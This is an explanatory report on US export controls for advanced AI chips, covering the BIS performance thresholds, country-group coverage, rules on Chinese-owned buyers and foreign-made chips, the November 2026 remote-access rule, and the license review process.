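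BIS does not classify network security equipment or DNA sequencers as computers, so they do not fall under 4A090 just because they contain a covered chip. Other products, such as computers with encryption functions, already had their own entries on the control list. In 2022 BIS covered these products with a general phrase about items that met the same performance limits, but exporters found it hard to apply. In 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with a new ".z" paragraph in each of nine existing entries.

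### Amendments since April 2024

In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security split License Exception NAC in two. NAC continued to cover exports to China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, and required notice. A new License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covered the remaining countries and did not require notice. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia came under ACA on the same terms as before.

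Later amendments added to the control without moving the thresholds for processors. In December 2024, BIS used *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* to create 3A090.c for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most accelerators. In January 2025, it began requiring factories that make or package advanced chips to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. A factory can therefore no longer simply accept a customer's assurance that a chip is below the limits. When it amended the provision in April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that factories could overcome the presumption by relying on approved or authorized chip designers or on approved packaging companies.

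In January 2025, BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restored the earlier license requirements for the country groups covered in 2023 and deleted several license exceptions. BIS's summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions no change to the TPP or density thresholds, or to NAC and ACA. Both exceptions predate the AI Diffusion Rule, so removing that rule would not by itself have ended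 them. The two tiers of October 2023 therefore appear to still determine which chips need a license in late 2026. ACA probably remains available for lesser chips, but this is less certain.

BIS has begun to use TPP for other purposes as well. In January 2026 it adopted more favorable review of applications to export chips to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, giving Nvidia's H200 as an example (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026). These chips still need a license. The November 2026 rule applies a limit of 12,000,000, equal to about 760 H100s, to the combined TPP that a data center provides to Chinese-owned and certain other customers.

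Current accelerators are far above the 3A090.a threshold. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, more than seven times the threshold. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) lists Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X among those that need a license for Chinese-owned buyers. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and falls in the same tier. Like the RTX 4090, Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 6,700, is covered by 3A090.a but eligible for ACA if that exception still stands. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still needs a license for the Gulf.

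## Which countries were covered, and why

For the October 2023 rule, BIS combined existing country groups from the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter needs a license to send a covered chip to any destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the destination is also in A:5 or A:6. At the end of 2023, the rule covered 45 destinations, including China and Macau. Most had been in these groups for years because of arms embargoes or concerns about missiles or national security, not because anyone suspected them of passing AI chips to China.

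### What the groups are for

The groups appear in a supplement to the part of the regulations on license exceptions. Group D is a table with five columns, one for each kind of concern, and a country can have marks in several of them. BIS refers to these columns elsewhere in the regulations when it withholds an exception or adds a restriction.

D:1 is for countries of national security concern, as BIS (2019) explained when it moved Venezuela there from Group B, a much larger group whose members can receive some controlled goods on easier terms. Most of the 23 countries in D:1 in 2023 had been under communist rule during the Cold War. Eleven were former Soviet republics, and China, Laos, Mongolia, North Korea and Vietnam were also on the list.

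D:4 is the country group for missile technology. In 2023, 15 of its 22 members were in the Middle East or North Africa. According to BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), exporters to D:4 countries face extra restrictions on goods for rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers, and they cannot use several license exceptions for missile-related items.

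Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department decides which countries to embargo, and BIS copies them into its own list. If the two lists differ, the State Department's prevails. The State Department can therefore change where AI chips need a license by imposing or lifting an arms embargo.

BIS left out the columns for nuclear concerns (D:2) and for chemical and biological weapons (D:3). Taiwan appears only in D:3, so the formula does not cover it.

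A:5 and A:6 are lists of partners that determine where exporters can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which allows shipments of many sensitive goods without an individual license. In 2023 the exception was available on the broadest terms for the 37 countries in A:5, mostly European allies, and on narrower terms for the eight in A:6: Albania, Cyprus, Israel, Malta, Mexico, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan. Both groups were in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2014), long before the chip controls.

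Few of these partners are on a D list, so in 2023 the exemption changed the result for only two countries, Israel and Cyprus.

### The 45 destinations

The table follows the official groups as of 1 January 2024, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024). It shows only the three columns the formula uses. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) named the same 45 destinations when BIS released the rule.

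| Region | Destinations | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | D:4 |
| Rest of the Middle East | Egypt, Jordan | D:4 |
| Rest of the Middle East | Iran, Lebanon, Syria | D:4, D:5 |
| Rest of the Middle East | Yemen | D:1, D:4 |
| Rest of the Middle East | Iraq | D:1, D:4, D:5 |
| Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan | D:1 |
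| Caucasus | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia | D:1 |
| Eastern Europe | Moldova | D:1 |
| Eastern Europe | Belarus, Russia | D:1, D:4, D:5 |
| South Asia | Pakistan | D:4 |
| South Asia | Afghanistan | D:5 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Laos, Mongolia, Vietnam | D:1 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Burma, Cambodia | D:1, D:5 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Macau | D:1, D:4 |
| East and Southeast Asia | China, North Korea | D:1, D:4, D:5 |
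| Africa | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe | D:5 |
| Africa | Libya | D:1, D:4, D:5 |
| Americas | Cuba, Haiti | D:5 |
| Americas | Venezuela | D:1, D:4, D:5 |

Earlier rules covered China and Macau, so the formula extended the control to 43 more destinations. Other sanctions already restricted exports of advanced chips to at least six of them (Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria). In practice, the change therefore affected about 37 countries.

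Of the 45 countries, 31 are in only one of the groups. Nine are only in D:4: the six Gulf states, Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan. Twelve are only in D:1, including Vietnam and all of Central Asia and the Caucasus. If BIS had used only the arms embargo list, exporters could still have sent chips to these 21 countries without a license.

### Four examples

In 2023, the United Arab Emirates was in country groups D:3 and D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6. Its D:4 listing was enough to require a license. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed it in D:4, more than a decade before the chip controls.

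Kazakhstan was in D:1 and D:3, and the rule covered it because of D:1. It was also in A:4, which lists members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Being in A:4 did not exempt Kazakhstan, because only A:5 and A:6 exempt a country.

Israel was in Country Group D:4, like the United Arab Emirates, but it was exempt because it was also in A:6. An exporter therefore needed a license to send H100s to Dubai but not to Tel Aviv. This is why Nvidia told investors that the rule excluded Israel.

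Cyprus was in D:5 because of a 1987 arms embargo, which Washington had begun suspending a year at a time. Cyprus was also in A:6 and therefore exempt as a destination. However, the rule had a separate test based on where a buyer or its parent company was headquartered, and that test referred to D:5 without repeating the exemption. Read literally, it required a license for a Cypriot company even if the chips stayed in Cyprus. BIS probably did not intend this. The 2026 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* no longer lists Cyprus in Group D.

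### BIS's reasons

BIS was worried about resale through countries with AI ties to China, and about Chinese companies' use of foreign subsidiaries and data centers. These concerns do not all apply to the same countries. Resale is easiest where many traders handle electronics and goods pass through quickly. A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary almost anywhere. Large data centers need cheap power, land and good network connections. A list based on these features would include parts of the Gulf, but it would differ greatly from a list of countries that raise missile concerns.

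The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the wider scope was meant to address "diversion concerns from these destinations" and noted why each country group existed: national security, missile proliferation or an arms embargo. Those reasons explain how the countries came to be on the lists, but they don't show that the countries were likely to pass chips to China. The bureau gave no country-by-country assessment and did not say which countries had the AI ties it was worried about, or why a shipment to Kuwait was riskier than one to Malaysia.

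A country that has trouble keeping missile parts from the wrong buyers may also have trouble controlling accelerators, because both tasks depend on inspections, honest paperwork and cooperation with American officials. BIS did not spell out this possible connection, which holds only if the lists reflect how well each country controls its trade now. BIS offered no evidence that they do.

BIS may have had such evidence from intelligence, much of which it could not have published. Outsiders can still compare the lists with what was publicly known about each country.

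### Where the lists fit the risk

The formula covers 11 of the 14 countries that border China by land, all except Bhutan, India and Nepal. Some, such as Laos and Pakistan, also have close political ties to Beijing. Vietnam has a large electronics industry that trades heavily with China. A land border gives smugglers more routes, though it matters less for accelerators than for bulky goods, since a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars can travel by air.

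The Emirates fit BIS's description well. Dubai is one of the world's main centers for reexporting goods, and the country had money and plans for large data centers. Its leading AI company, G42, had used Chinese equipment. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out that equipment to protect its relationship with American suppliers.

The public case for covering some other countries was much weaker. Bahrain, Jordan and Oman are in the same missile column as the Emirates, but none was known in 2023 for a large AI industry or for close research ties with China. Neither was Moldova, which is covered only because it is in D:1.

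The arms embargo list fits least well. Countries such as Eritrea, Haiti and South Sudan had almost no use for thousands of data center accelerators, so covering them cost exporters very few sales. A large order from one of them would have been suspicious in itself. The poor fit mainly hurt countries with real plans for AI and no known diversion problem, because their buyers now had to wait for permission.

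### The transit hubs left out

If BIS leaves out a country through which chips reach China, smugglers have a reason to move their business there. That is a more serious problem than requiring a license for a country with no diversion problem, where the requirement creates paperwork and delay.

The table shows seven countries that the 2023 formula left out and their position after a rule that BIS issued in November 2026.

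| Country | Groups in 2023 | License by destination, 2023 | License by destination, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | B | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | B | No | Yes |
| Thailand | B | No | Yes |
| Brazil | A:2, A:4, B | No | Yes |
| Singapore | A:6, B | No | Yes |
| India | A:5, B | No | No |
| Turkey | A:5, B | No | No |

None of the seven was on a D list in 2023. Singapore, India and Turkey were therefore already outside the formula, and BIS did not need the exemption for partners to leave them out. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had no special status as trusted partners, but they had not raised the kind of concerns about missiles, embargoes or national security that put other countries in Group D.

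Singapore has one of the world's busiest ports and is a regional base for many technology companies. Malaysia has a large semiconductor industry and was attracting data centers to the state of Johor, across the border from Singapore. A trader in either country could buy H100s without a license as long as no other restriction applied. The headquarters test covered Chinese-owned buyers there, but not a locally owned dealer that secretly planned to resell the chips.

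BIS already knew that partners could be transit points. In June 2022, it and the Treasury Department's financial crimes bureau warned banks about places through which restricted goods commonly reached Russia and Belarus. These included Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, which the 2023 formula covers, and India, Singapore and Turkey, which it does not. The warning is only indirect evidence about AI chips, because trade with Russia follows different routes from trade with China, but it shows that BIS could identify transit countries without relying on the D lists.

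Part of the problem is that groups A:5 and A:6 are based on how far the US government trusts other governments, while diversion usually depends on private companies. A friendly government may help American investigators after chips have been diverted, which is a good reason to treat its country more leniently, but companies there can still falsify documents or resell servers without its knowledge.

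According to Morrison Foerster, BIS cited diversion risks when it added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in November 2026. This is strong evidence that the 2023 lists eventually left important gaps, but weaker evidence that BIS should have included all five countries in 2023. Chinese demand for chips grew greatly over the next three years, and some buyers may have turned to these countries because chip exports to the Gulf and Central Asia now required licenses.

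### The case for existing lists

Using the groups saved time. For a new list, officials from several departments would have had to agree on each country, and every government concerned would have had a reason to lobby against being included. BIS was also worried about stockpiling, and said in reply to comments on the 2022 rule that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire equipment and parts.

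BIS could still have written a short list of high-risk countries, even if it had to expand the list later. It had added a single destination, Macau, in January 2023 and had chosen only some regions for its July 2023 letter to Nvidia. It had also been studying the effects of the first rule for a year.

A better argument for using the existing country groups is that exporters already check them for other products, many with software that does it automatically. One commenter on the October 2022 rule had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed, but made simpler and clearer rules one of its aims in 2023. Basing coverage on familiar groups helped with that, although the exemptions for A:5 and A:6 made it less simple than a plain list.

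Using existing country groups also let BIS avoid publicly accusing particular countries. The Gulf states host American forces and buy American weapons, and the United States was trying to deepen its relations with several of them. In September 2024, less than a year after the rule took effect, it named the Emirates a Major Defense Partner. An official finding that the country was a route for smuggling chips to China would have been awkward. With the existing groups, BIS could treat the Emirates the same way as dozens of other countries and keep any evidence about it private.

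As a result, governments had no specific accusation to respond to. A country that wanted the requirement lifted could not tell whether it should tighten its customs inspections, end research projects with Chinese universities or stop buying Huawei equipment. Formally, it had to be removed from a list based on missile or national security concerns, which might not require any of these steps.

Using existing lists also means that the chip requirement's coverage changes when the lists do. When the United States placed an arms embargo on Nicaragua in 2024, the country joined Group D and came under the chip requirement without a new chip rule. But officials can also loosen the chip controls by accident when they change a list for another purpose. BIS faced this problem with the Emirates in 2026.

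### The AI Diffusion Rule and the country scope in late 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 imposed a worldwide license requirement on chips in 3A090.a and formally replaced the 2023 formula with three tiers of countries. According to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, 18 close allies faced few restrictions, and a buyer in the middle tier could import up to about 1,700 H100s without a license or national limit. The lowest tier was essentially closed. The middle tier included the Emirates and Kazakhstan, as well as Israel, India, Malaysia, Singapore and Turkey, which the 2023 formula had not covered. BIS gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

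For the next 18 months, the written rule and the enforced rule covered different countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the bureau was not enforcing the new worldwide requirement by destination, though it still enforced the headquarters test everywhere. In practice, the 2023 formula still determined which countries exporters needed a license to ship to. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision on the non-enforcement policy. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought that the decision would have little practical effect, since the office cannot make BIS enforce a rule, but that it added to exporters' confusion.

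In early 2026, the administration considered another worldwide system, which would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, but the Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Meanwhile, officials negotiated separate terms with important buyers. In Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, former Commerce official Nazak Nikakhtar praised the confidential, case-by-case license conditions in the Saudi and Emirati agreements as stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule's national caps.

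On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, mainly to give it easier access to military, space and energy technology. Under the 2023 formula, leaving D:4 would also have ended the chip license requirement for every buyer in the country, so BIS added a provision that keeps the requirement but exempts approved recipients.

For chips, the rule for the Emirates now depends mostly on the buyer rather than the country. The first approved recipients were the Emirati government's own agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also approved G42 and its subsidiary Core42 until 6 April 2027, when they must apply again unless they have become American companies. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days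 to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

In November 2026, BIS restored the 2023 country groups in the regulations and added the five countries by name. The new rule excludes sales in those countries to qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the exporter reports the sales. In its announcement, BIS (2026) presented the rule as a measure against remote access to chips and did not mention the five countries.

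The requirement now applies to about 50 destinations, including the Emirates, which most likely remain under the July terms. Nearly all are still covered because of the lists BIS used in 2023. Singapore is in A:6, the group that exempted Israel and Cyprus from the original formula, but exports there need licenses because BIS named it individually.

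## Chinese-owned buyers, foreign factories and remote access

A Chinese company could avoid a control based on country lists by having its chips delivered somewhere else. BIS therefore added provisions to the October 2023 rule that depend on who owns the buyer and how the chip was made. They cover a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, and chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Dubai. They did not stop a Chinese customer from renting computing power in someone else's data center, which BIS began to restrict only in November 2026.

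### The headquarters test

Section 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the Export Administration Regulations applies in countries outside the 2023 lists, including close American allies. Sending a covered chip or computer there requires a license if the exporter knows that the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in Macau or a country in the arms embargo group D:5, which includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that companies from these places could otherwise set up cloud or data servers in other countries and keep training AI models on them.

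A seller therefore needs a license to deliver H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany or Japan. The seller needs one even if the Chinese company owns the subsidiary through a Singapore holding company, because the requirement depends on the ultimate parent.

The test does not apply to companies from most of the other listed countries when they operate abroad. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan are not in D:5, so in 2023 an Emirati company needed a license for H100s in Abu Dhabi but not for the same chips in a French data center. BIS was evidently more worried that chips might be moved from the Gulf to China than that Gulf companies would use them.

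The test also doesn't depend on a company's investors, managers or customers unless they change where the company or its parent is based. Chinese founders could start an independent company in Singapore, run it from there and buy chips as a Singaporean firm.

This provision also depends on what the exporter knows. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when an exporter deliberately avoids learning the facts. An exporter therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who owns a customer, but it has not broken this provision if the customer deceives it with convincing ownership papers. The destination requirement applies whatever the exporter knows about the buyer, so a shipment of H100s to Dubai needs a license in either case.

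License Exception NAC covered less capable chips. Under it, exporters could ship L40s or RTX 4090s to a Chinese-owned company in an unlisted country without the individual license that the headquarters test would otherwise have required. They did not have to notify BIS either.

After BIS retreated from the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether the test still applied until BIS guidance settled the question in May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates as examples of places where a Chinese-owned recipient still needed a license, and warns exporters not to rely on the recipient's location alone.

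### Chips made abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced accelerators, and sellers can ship them to customers without bringing them to the United States. BIS claims authority over these chips through the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(h). A "direct product" is something that results immediately from the use of particular technology or software.

Under this rule, American regulations cover a foreign-made chip if it meets both a production condition and a destination condition. A chip meets the production condition if it, or the essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Advanced chip factories all depend on American equipment, so in practice almost every accelerator meets this condition.

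In October 2023, BIS widened the destination condition, which had covered only chips going to China or Macau, to all the countries on the new list. It also applied the condition worldwide to chips for companies that meet the headquarters test. The condition is met if such a company takes part in the transaction as purchaser, intermediary or end user, even if it does not receive the chips itself. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by buying chips in its own name and sending them to an unrelated company's warehouse in Thailand.

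Without this change, a seller might have argued that a chip shipped from Taiwan to Dubai was outside US jurisdiction. Even a company with no American owner, such as a British chip designer that used a Taiwanese factory, now needed a US license to sell a sufficiently powerful accelerator in Saudi Arabia.

A foreign dealer may not know that a chip is subject to American rules, especially after it has changed owners several times. BIS began requiring exporters to print the control list number on the commercial invoice for covered chips and computers, and to state whether a chip belongs in 3A090.a or 3A090.b. It also provided a model certificate that companies can pass up or down a supply chain to show which products the foreign direct product rules cover. These documents help honest resellers comply but do little to stop a dealer who intends to ignore the rules.

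BIS also restricted Chinese chip designers that use foreign factories. Section 744.23(a)(3)(ii) applies when a company based in Macau or a D:5 country uses specified American software to develop the production technology for a covered chip. It requires a license to send that technology from Macau or a D:5 country to a factory anywhere in the world, so the restriction applies before the factory makes any chips.

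The AI Diffusion Rule later extended the destination condition worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept that scope when it removed most of the rule in November 2026. An accelerator from a Taiwanese factory is now subject to American regulations wherever it goes, although shipments to many destinations still do not require a license.

### The warning sign for chip factories

A contract factory often cannot tell whether a customer's chip exceeds the thresholds, because total processing performance depends on the design and the finished chip's speed, which the customer may not share. The factory does know the chip's size and roughly how many transistors fit into each square millimetre.

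BIS therefore gave factories a simpler sign to look for. Its list of "red flags" describes circumstances that a company should investigate before selling a product. Red flag 19, added in October 2023, covers products that contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. If an order for such a product is for one of the listed countries, or for a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, BIS considers it highly likely that the product needs a license.

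The factory can resolve the red flag by establishing that the chip is below the thresholds, for example by asking the customer for more information. It can also ask BIS for help by submitting a license application, though BIS encouraged factories to try to resolve the question themselves first.

The sign is only a rough guide, as Nvidia's chips show. The A100, with 54 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, fits it. So does the H20, which has about 80 billion transistors but does not need a license under the 2023 thresholds. The L40S has about 76 billion transistors and is in the stricter tier, but it does not fit because it uses ordinary graphics memory. A designer could avoid the sign by using the same kind of memory, though the chip would lose some performance.

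The red flag also applies only if the factory knows that the product meets the description. Companies usually attach high-bandwidth memory when they package the chip, and a different contractor may do the packaging. The factory that makes the processor might therefore count the transistors correctly without knowing about the memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for more comments on how to help factories recognize covered products. In January 2025 it imposed stricter checks in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it presented as a response to public requests for additional procedures. The rule made factories presume that an advanced logic chip is in 3A090.a. A factory now has to show that the chip is not covered, whereas the 2023 red flag required it to investigate only if it noticed the signs. In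 November 2026, BIS reduced the ways a factory can show this when the chip's designer is not on BIS's approved or authorized lists. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

### Assembly and testing in the listed countries

Many accelerators pass through a listed country before they reach their users. A company may mount chips on circuit boards in China, or test servers in Vietnam, for customers in the United States. The October 2023 rule would have required a license for each delivery of chips or servers for this work, even if the company was only sending them to its own plant.

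To avoid disrupting this work, BIS issued a temporary general license, which allowed integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution without individual license applications. The recipient had to be in a listed country but could not have its headquarters or ultimate parent in one. The chips had to go to users outside the listed countries who were not based in Macau or a D:5 country.

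An American or Taiwanese company could therefore keep using its own test site in Vietnam, but a Vietnamese contractor doing the same work did not qualify for the general license. This gave foreign companies a reason to keep the work in their own plants or to choose contractors based elsewhere. The license also did not override restrictions on particular users and uses, such as the Entity List.

BIS set the general license to expire on 31 December 2025. Almost a year before that date, BIS created a more permanent alternative in the AI Diffusion Rule, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes ACM as building on the general license. ACM covers private companies that develop, produce or store the chips before delivery, and the regulations define production to include assembly, inspection and testing.

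ACM covers finished chips bound for more countries than the general license did. The general license required users to be outside all the listed countries, while Hogan Lovells, another law firm, describes ACM as covering products for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries. A company could use ACM to test servers in Vietnam that it would later sell in Saudi Arabia, although the sale itself might still need a license.

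BIS kept ACM when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, so companies with test sites in countries such as Vietnam still have a way to use those sites without individual licenses, whether or not BIS extended the older general license.

### Six H100 transactions

The table shows how these provisions apply to six deliveries of H100s, assuming that no recipient is on a restricted list and that the seller knows who owns each recipient and has no reason to suspect resale or a forbidden use.

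| Recipient | License needed under the October 2023 rule? | Provision | License needed in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati firm in Abu Dhabi | Yes | Destination, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) | Yes, unless BIS has approved the firm |
| US cloud company's data center in Abu Dhabi | Yes | Destination, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) | No for approved companies, such as Microsoft; yes for others |
| Chinese firm's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi | Yes | Destination, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) | Yes |
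| Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | Headquarters test, § 744.23(a)(3)(i) | Yes |
| Singaporean firm in Singapore | No | None | Yes |
| US firm's test site in Vietnam | No individual license | Destination, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii), but the temporary general license authorizes the delivery | Probably not, if the site meets the terms of ACM |

If the chips come directly from Taiwan, the foreign direct product rule makes the first four deliveries subject to American regulations. The license requirement itself comes from the provision in the table.

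All three recipients in Abu Dhabi needed a license because of their location. Ownership affected only how officials reviewed the application, and they applied a much stricter standard to the Chinese subsidiary. In Singapore, whether the seller had to apply at all depended on the recipient's ownership.

If the American firm in the Vietnamese example kept the H100s in Vietnam after testing to run its own AI models, the general license would not cover them and the firm would need an individual license.

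The Singaporean firm could receive its chips freely in 2023 and rent them to customers in China.

### Renting computing power

BIS had decided long before the chip controls that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations. BIS confirmed this position in 2014. The agency took the same view of hosted software, as long as foreign users could not download it and did not receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

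The headquarters test did not restrict remote access, because it concerns the company that receives the chips. A supplier needed a license to ship H100s to a Chinese firm's data center in Singapore, but the firm could rent the same number from a Singaporean company. The owner of rented machines can see who is using them and can cut off access. For training a model, though, renting may work nearly as well as owning, since the customer can copy the finished model's files to China.

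ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal regardless of the rules on renting out computing power.

In its October 2023 request for comments on cloud providers, BIS raised the idea of making them verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to do these checks and to report when foreign customers trained certain large AI models. It had not finalized the proposal when the administration changed a year later.

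Under one of the AI Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, chip buyers had to sign a certification that also covered access through the cloud. According to Hogan Lovells, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment if the order's combined TPP exceeded 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS abandoned enforcement of the rule before this requirement could have much effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used license conditions. When it eased its policy on H200-class chips for China in January 2026, it required recipients to screen their customers and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. Such conditions bind only recipients whose chips need a license.

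### Bills in Congress

On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill giving BIS direct authority over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access and punish violations, as it does for exports.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis".

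The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the aim, but its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. As of mid-November 2026, only the House had passed the bill.

In June 2026, House members Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, proposed a weaker measure. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A company could therefore choose not to report a profitable customer.

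### The November 2026 rule

The administration acted before Congress finished, issuing a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

The new section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer chips if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to companies with a parent there. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. The section does not define renting computing power as an export. BIS was still regulating the movement and use of the chips, which it already had the authority to do.

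The rule also covers a change of use after delivery. If a Malaysian company bought H100s, even second-hand, for local customers and later rented more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers, it would need a license for the change.

The limit is well below what a large training run needs. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit. A provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting one system among several buildings, because BIS adds together linked data centers that share resources and balance work. A Chinese customer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers. That would be useful for answering users' questions or running many small experiments, but much less useful for one large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange results.

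Data centers already serving such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license. Otherwise they risk future export restrictions. ABC News reported that overseas data centers serving companies from the embargoed countries must also identify their end users.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The same accelerators can run a recommendation system or train a language model, so the exemption works only if the data center's owner knows what its customers are doing.

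Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data center arrangements "contestable". If BIS now regards some of those arrangements as violations, companies that relied on its 2009 and 2014 opinions may disagree. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old position on cloud computing but doesn't completely overturn it.

The new requirement appears not to cover chips that stay in US data centers, because it applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The House bill would cover foreign users' remote access to those chips, because its definition depends on the distance between the user and the chip, not on whether the chip has been exported.

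## How applications are decided, and why they were delayed

The October 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for most applications to export chips to the Gulf and Central Asia. By May 2024, however, officials were reportedly delaying large orders for the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar while the government worked out a strategy for the region. A second slowdown began in early 2025. It affected many kinds of exports, and most of its reported causes were within the Commerce Department.

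### Filing an application

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Under *Part 748*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on applications, the server maker files electronically and gives the name and address of every party to the sale. Only someone in the United States can apply for a license to export goods from the country, but a foreign company can apply for a license to reexport them.

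For the most powerful AI chips, the applicant must also attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026. The order can be contingent on the license, but the seller and buyer must agree on a sale before officials will consider the application. Before then, a seller can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a license is likely, but the opinion does not bind the bureau.

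Because applications are confidential, most of what outsiders know about delays comes from companies, industry groups and unnamed officials.

### Review by four departments

Under *Part 750* of its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks each license application within nine days of registering it, to confirm that it is complete and that the exporter has classified the product correctly. BIS then decides the case itself or refers it to other departments. Officials consider the product and its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence.

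The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application. Defense and State are particularly interested in goods that BIS controls for regional stability, which include AI chips. Energy concentrates on nuclear risks. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and their legal basis. If a department misses the deadline, BIS can treat it as having no objection.

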